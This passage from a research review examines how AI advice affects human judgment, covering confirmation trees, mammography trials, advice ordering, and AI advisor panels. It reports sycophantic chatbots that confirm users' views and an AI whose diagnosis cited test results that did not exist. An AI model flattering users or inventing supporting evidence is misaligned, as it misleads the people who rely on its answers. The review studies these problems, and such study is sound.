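| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When the chatbot had no instructions on how to choose numbers, it produced much the same results as when it deliberately confirmed people's guesses. The large drop in confidence among people who saw random numbers was appropriate, since most of them had not found the rule and now had reason to doubt their guess. In that group, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming numbers, but that difference is probably too small to explain a fivefold difference in success.

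The evidence that confirming examples hinder discovery is weaker than the evidence that they raise confidence. The gap between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the default chatbot chose examples to please users, since it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Another version had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, no fewer than with the default.

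Here the advice shifts toward the user's judgment, which is the reverse of the illusion of confirmation that Koehler and Beauregard found, but the effect on confidence is the same.

### Influence that carries over to later cases

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice on a case can't be influenced by that advice, but they can still be influenced by its advice on earlier cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although that was the correct answer only 50% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as "more sad".

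The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the pictures don't predict the labels well, a model can score better by favouring the more common label. The model reproduced a 3-point bias toward "sad" when it was trained on accurate labels, but answered "more sad" every time when it was trained on random labels with the same bias.

A new group of 50 people then gave their own answer for each set of faces, saw the model's answer, and could change theirs. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the model's answer for the same faces. A comparison group that saw other people's answers developed no such bias.

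In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. A perfectly accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong.

Learning from an AI is often good, and someone who believes the AI is more accurate has reason to do it. But the AI's past influence gives the person and the AI a shared source of error in later cases. If doctors have worked with an AI for a year, their first opinions may already reflect some of its tendencies. Hiding its answer on the next patient won't remove that influence, and agreement between the doctors and the AI will be weaker evidence that they are right than it was at the start.

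### Choosing an advisor that agrees

People also choose which AIs to consult, and this can make agreement weaker evidence even if every AI answers honestly. Suppose the person in the yes-or-no example asks up to three AIs and stops at the first one that agrees. Each AI is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. At least one will agree on 99% of the questions the person got right and on 49% of those the person got wrong. The person therefore finds support on 84 of the 100 questions and is right on 69 of those, or 83%. If the person had consulted a single AI chosen in advance, they would be right on 90% of the questions where it agreed.

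Some evidence suggests that people prefer AI that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. In work by Cheng and colleagues, users trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues also found greater dependence on such models. Since user ratings help train chatbots, these preferences can make future models more agreeable.

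*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. The researchers gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation, and used an earlier questionnaire about their values to predict which option each person would favour. Participants then read replies from three AI advisors and chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

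| What the advisor recommended | Whose values its reasons reflected | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the person's values favoured | The person's | 31% |
| The option the person's values favoured | Competing values | 29% |
| The opposite option | The person's | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view when it appeals to things they care about. But two of the three advisors recommended the same option, so anyone who liked that option had to choose between them. Those two advisors together received 60% of the choices. The questionnaire measured general values, not what participants wanted to do in each dilemma. If people simply picked an advisor whose recommendation they agreed with, and the questionnaire predicted their view 60% of the time, the results would be much the same.

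Preferences shifted when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict or screening job candidates. The advisor that matched both their values and their predicted decision gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the previously most popular one, after which neither had a clear lead. Participants were less willing to use any advisor the more control it had. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult and 38% of choices about which to let act for them. To find out whether participants were seeking a challenge or agreement, researchers would need to ask for their intended decision before showing them any advice.

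## Whether separate judgments beat advice

If people and AI systems distort each other's answers, an obvious remedy is to have them answer separately and then combine the answers. The case for doing this instead of giving people advice rests on three premises. People and AI systems share fewer errors when they answer separately. A simple rule can use the differences between their answers to correct mistakes. And people who receive advice can't make these corrections themselves, because they are poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

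The main rule that researchers have tested against advice is the hybrid confirmation tree, which *Confirmation trees* proposed in 2023. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person (the tiebreaker) gives the final answer without AI advice. Breast screening already works in a similar way without AI. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference may follow, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

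### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice using ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Some answers came from people working alone and others from people who had the AI's advice. Nobody had taken part in a tree, so the researchers simulated one by pairing people who had judged the same case alone, treating one as the first person and the other as the tiebreaker, and averaging the results over all pairs.

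The tree was more accurate in every dataset, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). But the pooled figure weights each case equally, and more than half of the cases come from the rearrest study, where the gain was 5.8 points. If each dataset is weighted equally, the average gain is about 3.4 points. In four of the ten datasets, the interval around the gain included zero.

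Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tree did better than 11 of these, about as well as two, and worse than three. But in three of the 11, participants saw highlighted words or example reviews without the AI's answer, so they had no advice to follow. Of the other eight gains, only the one among dermatologists has an interval that excludes zero.

All three losses came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI 87%. The tiebreakers were practically guessing, so they discarded many of the AI's correct answers.

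### What happens after a disagreement

The tree and AI advice differ mainly in how they settle disagreements between a person and the AI. An advised person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, while a tiebreaker makes a new judgment of the case. When the AI was right, advised people adopted its answer in 34% of disagreements, and tiebreakers sided with it in 71%. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer in 80%, and tiebreakers sided against the AI in 47%.

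Every 100 cases included about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. The next table applies the rates to those numbers and adds a rule of always taking the AI's answer.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (of 21) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 13) | Total correct (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Tiebreaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
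| Always the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Tiebreakers settle three or four more cases correctly than advised people do, but no more than someone who always sides with the AI.

The rates support the premise that advised people are poor at telling good advice from bad, but tiebreakers are hardly better. Discrimination ability is about 0.43 for advised people and 0.48 for tiebreakers. The two groups differ far more in response bias, which is 0.63 for advised people and −0.31 for tiebreakers. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results with advice to both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. On these average rates, too little use of advice explains nearly all of the gap. If advised people had sided with the AI as readily as tiebreakers did, but were no better at spotting its errors, they would have settled about 20.7 of the 34 disagreements correctly. Tiebreakers may find it easier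 to side with the AI because they have no earlier answer to defend.

In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer adoption rates from group averages. Clinical studies that recorded both answers from each person show similar results. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists the outcomes of seven such studies, one of which is also in the ten datasets. By the paper's counts, when advice contradicted their own answers, clinicians in the other six studies adopted 34% of the correct advice and rejected 83% of the incorrect advice. However, about four fifths of those disagreements come from a single large endoscopy project.

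The premise about shared errors needs more qualification. When the AI was wrong, the tree's final answers were correct about 12 percentage points less often than those of advised people, even though nobody in the tree had seen the AI's answer. When the AI was right, the tree's answers were correct about 10 points more often. *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, a web page about earlier work on skin cancer images, credits the tree's advantage to advised people copying the AI's mistakes. Across the ten datasets, the advantage came instead from the tree accepting more of the AI's correct answers.

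Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong. They had not seen its answer, so many of the cases that mislead the AI must also mislead people. The tree did better than advice because the AI was right 77% of the time overall. If the gaps of 10 and 12 points stayed the same, the tree would do worse than advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

### Beating the AI alone

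Berger and colleagues give a formula for each method. They assume that errors are independent and that an advised person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. If P is each person's accuracy and A is the AI's, then

accuracy of the tree = P × A + P × (1 − A) × P + (1 − P) × A × P

accuracy with advice = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − P) × A × hit rate

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and the person adopts 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of incorrect opposing advice. Then

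tree: 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 ≈ 0.83

advice: 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 ≈ 0.75

The AI alone scores 0.80, so letting an advised person decide makes the result worse, while the tree makes it slightly better.

The tree gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, so the AI's answer loses only when both people oppose it. When two people who are each right 70% of the time agree, they are right about 84% of the time. They should therefore outvote the AI only if its accuracy is below 84%. An AI that is right 90% of the time would do better alone, because the tree would be right about 87% of the time.

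Shared errors make it even harder to beat the AI. In all six datasets examined in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, even where the AI was only slightly better than people. The tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. In five of the six datasets, people's answers overlapped more with each other's than with the AI's, which is a good reason to give one of the three votes to a machine. But an organisation that cared only about accuracy on cases like these would have done better to let the AI decide. The tree makes more sense where the law requires a human decision, or where nobody can be sure that the AI will stay as accurate as it was in testing.

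People with AI advice also usually do worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Collins cites, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents collect 1,955 results, all with generative AI and almost all from newer experiments. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

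These averages don't show that separate judgments would have done better. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so there was almost nothing to compare advice with. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that doesn't involve two separate judgments of the same question.

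Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests advice can sometimes beat separate judgments. The AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help on the birds, and 55% alone and 69% with help on the reviews. By the formula, the tree would score 88% on the birds and 66% on the reviews, and shared errors would probably lower both figures. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on each type of case, which may have helped them decide when to follow it.

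Campagner and colleagues show that, to beat a more accurate AI, an advised person who never departs from an answer both parties gave must overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly. In three of the seven studies, clinicians with advice were more accurate than both the AI and clinicians without advice. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts show that clinicians in those four studies overruled the AI too often. After disagreements, they rejected 85 to 91% of wrong advice but adopted only 16 to 41% of correct advice.

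### What the second person adds

The tree used a second person as a tiebreaker in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It therefore used an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, while advice used one, so some of the tree's gain over advice may come from the second person's knowledge.

Studies in which the same people answered with and without advice provide some evidence for this. Berger and colleagues divided participants into low, middle and high performers by their unaided accuracy. With a high-performing tiebreaker, low performers did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice. With a low-performing tiebreaker, low performers did about 1 point worse and high performers about 3 points worse. The benefit of a high-performing tiebreaker is probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers that they then used in the tree. Lucky guesses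 would therefore raise both a person's rank and the tree's accuracy.

If skilled tiebreakers matter this much, organisations could have junior staff judge every case and save their experts for the disagreements. But a fair test of separate judgments should also give people who see the AI's advice a second opinion, for instance whenever they want to overrule the AI. It should also use tiebreakers who know that a case is disputed, unlike the people in these datasets, because they might look harder or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

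A rule can also combine separate answers without a second person, but its options are limited if each party gives only a yes or no. A rule that sides with the same party in every disagreement can't be more accurate than the better of the two. A rule that answers yes whenever either party does can be more accurate than both if yes is usually the right answer. Suppose yes is right in 80% of cases, and the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, whether the right answer is yes or no. If their errors are independent, this rule is right 86% of the time. If yes and no are right equally often, it is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. With confidence ratings, a rule can weigh each disagreement separately. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) applies this idea to a test in which 171 neuroscience experts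 had to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results.

Suppose a person is 60% sure that the answer is yes (odds of 1.5 to 1) and an AI is 90% sure that it is no (9 to 1). If their errors are independent and neither favoured an answer at the start, the combined odds are 6 to 1 for no. If the person were 95% sure (19 to 1), the combined odds would be about 2 to 1 for yes. The method depends on both being right about as often as their confidence implies, because an overconfident person would override the AI too often.

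Steyvers and colleagues published a Bayesian model for combining human and AI judgments in 2022, and Zöller and colleagues later combined diagnoses from doctors and language models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding a single AI to a group of doctors in the second study substantially improved the group's diagnoses. When the AI failed, the doctors often knew the right answer. This is good evidence that separate answers are worth combining, but it doesn't show that they beat advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* points out that both studies' methods need complex weights and a lot of past data, neither of which the tree needs.

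### What people learn from advice

People can learn from advice, a benefit that comparisons of single decisions miss. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested this in three experiments with human advisors. In the first, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions, some saw an advisor's estimate on each of 20 further questions, once they had given their own initial answer.

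In this second phase, students with advisors gave initial answers that were off by 47% on average, compared with 70% for students without advisors. Students with advisors gave these answers before seeing any advice on the question, so the improvement must have come from advice on earlier questions. Moving toward the advisor's estimate then reduced their error by only another 5 percentage points. Across the three experiments, learning from earlier advice accounted for 76 to 94% of the total benefit of good or moderately good advice. Poor advice did not detectably harm later initial answers, perhaps because students could see it was implausible.

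The students probably learned roughly how large the distances should be. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has much less of that kind of knowledge left to gain. The experiments also didn't test whether the improvement lasted after the advice stopped.

People who learn from an AI can also pick up its biases, as in the experiments by Glickman and Sharot. An organisation that accepts this risk could still get some of the benefit of learning while keeping the answers on each case separate. It would record both answers, settle the case, and only then show the person the AI's answer.

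Feedback on the correct answer could help people learn when to trust the AI, but most experiments don't provide it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants such feedback. People working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations when they received both explanations and feedback, but did worse by 0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. The interval around the 0.30 estimate includes zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

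The ten datasets contain weak evidence of the same effect. In two of them, participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and learned after each review whether they had been right. The tree beat advice by only about 0.3 and 2.2 points on these tasks. However, both tasks come from one experiment, and the researchers deliberately chose reviews that were easy to classify.

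### Evidence from breast screening

Mammography studies have tested separate readings in practice. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI found a scan suspicious, the scan went to a consensus conference, where the doctors could see what the AI had marked.

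| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans sent to the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |

The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, and it missed 13 that at least one of them had found. This supports the premise that separate readers make different mistakes. Each extra cancer came with about 15 extra recalls. The missed cancers also differed in type. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a less aggressive type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The 115 cancers don't include any that all three readers missed, so the study can't show how many errors they shared.

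The German study used a more sensitive rule than the confirmation tree, because a single suspicion was enough to send a scan to the conference. A tree can also be made more sensitive by setting the AI to mark nearly every scan as suspicious, so that one person's suspicion is enough for a positive result. If the AI is set to mark almost none, both people have to be suspicious for a positive result. *The hybrid confirmation tree* suggests that the first setting may suit cancer screening and the second may suit investment decisions, where false positives are costly.

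The strongest trial evidence, however, comes from a system that gives radiologists advice. In the Swedish trial MASAI, an AI sent low-risk and medium-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it showed the radiologists its findings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to standard reading by two radiologists. The system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the system, though the difference was not statistically significant.

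In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Replacing one of two radiologists with the AI raised the number of cancers found by about 4% (confidence interval: no change to 9%). In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection by 13.8%.

The larger gains with advice don't show that advice is better than separation. AI-STREAM measured the AI's benefit against a single radiologist, who misses more cancers than two do, so the AI had more left to find. MASAI changed who read each scan as well as what the radiologists saw, so its gain may not come from advice alone. None of these studies tested the same AI both as an advisor and as a separate reader.

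## Ways to present advice so that it stays informative

Many organisations will keep using AI as an advisor because paying a second person to settle every disputed case is expensive. They can still choose when people see the advice, what comes with it, and what the AI is told about the person's opinion before it answers. These choices can improve the final decision while making agreement between the person and the AI weaker evidence that the decision is right, or the reverse.

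### Answering before seeing the advice

Public agencies often show officials an AI's assessment before asking for their own. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. They ran two experiments to test whether people do better when they judge before seeing the AI's assessment.

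In the first, 150 Spanish laypeople assessed three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements, which either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An invented AI gave the correct rating in two cases and the opposite rating in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first.

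When the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first gave the correct rating on their own, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's rating. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's rating too. When they then confirmed or changed it, 43% chose the correct rating, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating outright, while 67 settled on "medium", which the researchers counted as incorrect. "Medium" is a fairly reasonable answer for someone whose own reading conflicts with a source of unknown accuracy, so the fall from 66% to 43% somewhat overstates the harm. Seeing the AI's advice first also helped people with the other two cases, and 63% of them judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

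The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases, clearer witness statements and a scale from 0 to 100 for people's own judgments. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its rating first gave judgments 9 to 10 points closer to it. When it was right, seeing its rating first made no reliable difference, perhaps because the statements were so clear that a correct rating added little. The order again barely affected the answers people gave while they could see the AI's rating. In each group, about 30% correctly answered all three cases in which the AI was wrong.

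Other experiments give mixed results on whether answering first improves final decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) compared answering first with seeing the algorithm's advice first for predictions of rearrest, and found no anchoring on the algorithm. Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, reports similar gains in accuracy and similar reliance on the AI in both orders. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues also scored similarly in both orders.

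The best reason to ask people for an answer before they see the advice is therefore that it records a separate judgment. Asking first may do little to improve the final decision, so an organisation that discards the first answer loses most of the benefit.

The main drawback is that people may defend an answer once they have given it. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person and the AI disagree on 38, and the AI is right on 24 of those. If answering first makes the person 20 percentage points less likely to accept any opposing advice, they will reject about five more correct answers and about three more wrong ones. The same stubbornness would help if the AI were less accurate than the person.

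Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should point out possible mistakes, and an auditor or committee should settle disagreements. They didn't test this arrangement, though it resembles the hybrid confirmation tree.

### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation helps people judge advice only if it is more convincing when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its explanations convince readers in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a convincing explanation raises the probability that the advice is right from 75% to only 77%.

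Explanations have done little to prevent over-reliance, which isn't surprising, since language models can write fluent explanations for wrong answers. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations only slightly reduced the harm from a biased model. In the car-price experiment, explanations and separate verdicts mainly made people agree with the AI more often.

An explanation is more useful if it contains something the reader can check. The AI that misdiagnosed the woman with myasthenia gravis cited results from a muscle test, and a doctor who looked for those results in the case notes would have found none. But checking takes time, and a reader in a hurry may trust the advice more just because it comes with a detailed reason.

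Stated confidence can be more valuable than an explanation, because it can help people decide which answers to accept. Suppose a person is right on 75% of all cases, and an AI is right on 95% of the half where it reports high confidence and 65% of the half where it reports low confidence.

| Whose answer the person uses | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always their own | 75% |
| Always the AI's | 80% |
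| The AI's when it is confident, otherwise their own | 85% |
| Their own when the AI is confident, otherwise the AI's | 70% |

An experiment with radiologists gives the last row some support. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an AI tool that outperformed two thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they frequently overrode its confident predictions. They may not have known how reliable the tool was at each level of confidence.

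The figures in the table also depend on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. Kumaran found that the confidence a model states in words can reflect its readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. Showing people how often the AI was right on past cases with similar confidence would be safer, but that requires a record of outcomes, which many organisations don't have.

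### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are designs meant to make people work through a problem before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by having people identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and find a substitute for it. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's wrong advice followed it less and did better than those who saw it first. But no group avoided over-reliance completely. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well reject those designs.

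Thinking longer doesn't necessarily help if people can't find the relevant evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised again. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

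After doing their research, participants chose the right answer 74% of the time, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. The research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Finding no contradiction justifies slightly more confidence in an AI's answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction in 30% of the cases where it is wrong and never when it is right. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 81%, and someone who finds one should lower it to zero. Average confidence in the AI's wrong answers should therefore fall, in this example to about 57%, but in the experiment it rose.

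That supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. However, the most accessible websites may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case even an impartial reader could have become more confident.

Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts examined the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. An AI is poorly placed to suggest what to check when it can't identify the errors in its own answer.

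Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On the general knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to right answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. Hard questions may take longer to discuss, or people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy raises scores without people checking the chatbot's answers, but it stops helping once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

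### Arguments for both sides

Having the AI argue for each option can also avoid one-sided influence. In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four difficult two-option questions each and let them chat with an older OpenAI model. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
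| People who also saw arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The arguments may have helped a little, but the 4-point gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error. Even with the arguments, people were no more accurate than the model.

Two-sided arguments have done better in experiments on debate, where two advisors (people or AI models) argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Recchia and colleagues cite two studies in which judges did better with debates than with a single advisor. But in those studies the single advisor argued for the right answer only half the time, so its choice of side was no evidence of which answer was right. An ordinary advisor recommends the answer it considers best. If it is right 75% of the time, its recommendation is valuable evidence, and presenting arguments for both sides can hide that recommendation. Recchia and colleagues knew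 of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with a leading model that chose its own side.

When a judgment call has no right answer, hiding the AI's preference does less harm. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose two-sided arguments for these decisions, after finding that analysts mostly chose the option their agent had argued for. According to KIberblick, they also propose that an agent ask for the expert's view before giving its own and point out each decision as it comes up. They suggest that experts deliberately state their own assumptions, and that organisations determine which decisions need independent judgment and set aside time for them.

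The farming trial didn't test any of these proposals, because every agent in it argued for one side. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues provide some evidence on asking for the person's view first and on arguing both sides, but only for questions with right answers.

Researchers have tested something close to pointing out decisions. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated trade article, summarises two studies from that year, one from the University of Washington and one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Both showed people the choices an agent had made without being asked. People deferred less to the agent and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. Neither study tested coding agents or decisions with real consequences, and neither compared this design with an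 agent that asks questions before it starts.

Letting people watch an agent work may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In interviews for the DeepMind study, 10 of 12 users said they watched agents to catch errors, but 11 drifted to other work, and seven of those turned to their phones or social media. A list of decisions at least gives people something specific to review when they return.

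### Panels of AI advisors

Several AI advisors can show a person where the answer is uncertain, but their agreement can also pressure the person to conform. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AIs with 260 online workers in Japan. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. The advisors were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of cases, while participants' initial answers were right on 64%.

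In two of the tasks, people made better decisions with three advisors than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisors and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table shows how often people ended up with the majority's answer after a panel of three disagreed with their initial answer.

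| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People followed unanimous panels much more often than split ones, but were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong. Their discrimination ability, calculated with the earlier formula, was between about −0.2 and 0.5 in all six combinations. The figures for unanimous and wrong panels are particularly rough because participants varied so much.

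The response to unanimous panels that Tsuchiya and Baba describe as over-reliance was partly reasonable. If three advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous panel is right 93% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time. It makes sense to follow the unanimous panel more readily, even though this makes its rare mistakes harder to catch. Real chatbots often share errors, so their agreement would deserve less trust than in this calculation.

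With five advisors, accuracy improved when the vote was four to one but not when it was three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. If advisors' errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is as reliable as a two-to-one majority, and both are right 70% of the time. Yet people did benefit from two-to-one majorities. Confusion could explain the difference, but it could also be that the cases that divided five advisors almost evenly were harder, making the majority less reliable.

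The evidence that people felt socially pressured is weak. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the pressure they felt from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, whatever the size of the panel. Those who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, and one such result could easily occur by chance. Some participants did write that repeated similar opinions had pushed them to follow the advice, but others said they had simply treated it as a vote.

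If an organisation uses a panel, it should show each advisor's answer instead of just the majority's. A lone dissent seems to leave people freer to keep their own view, and it is a useful sign that the answer is less certain. Showing every answer means more reading for each decision, and going from three advisors to five added reading without any measurable benefit.

### Keeping the person's opinion out of the prompt

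An AI's judgment is easier to protect than a person's. People can't forget advice they have seen, but an AI in a new session has no access to an opinion unless someone includes it. This works only if the session has no memory of earlier conversations, since some chatbots keep notes about their users.

Leaving an opinion out is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it, as the trial by Everett and colleagues showed. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, "we think" did far more damage than "I think". A neutral question avoids both problems. For example, a shop manager might ask "What should we charge for this lamp?" instead of "Our pricing director suggests £49. Does that seem right?"

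The second version of that question contains two influences. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes the suggested price, which acts as an anchor, from the authority of whoever suggests it. The paper also notes that a person's bias can affect only as many decisions as that person can make, while a language model's bias has no such natural limit.

Forms with a prefilled answer are another risk. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which players chose among baskets of prizes. People took a preselected basket about 88% of the time, and several AI models did so 99 to 100% of the time. A form that an AI completes should therefore leave the answer blank.

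Withholding a user's opinion from the model also removes information, because the user may be right. At the average rates that Seo and colleagues report, a model that is right on 57% of questions alone would be right on about 69% if it saw the opinions of users who are right 70% of the time. But that gain comes largely from the users' own knowledge, since they were already right 70% of the time without the model. Withholding the opinion therefore loses little if someone records it elsewhere and compares it with the model's answer afterwards.

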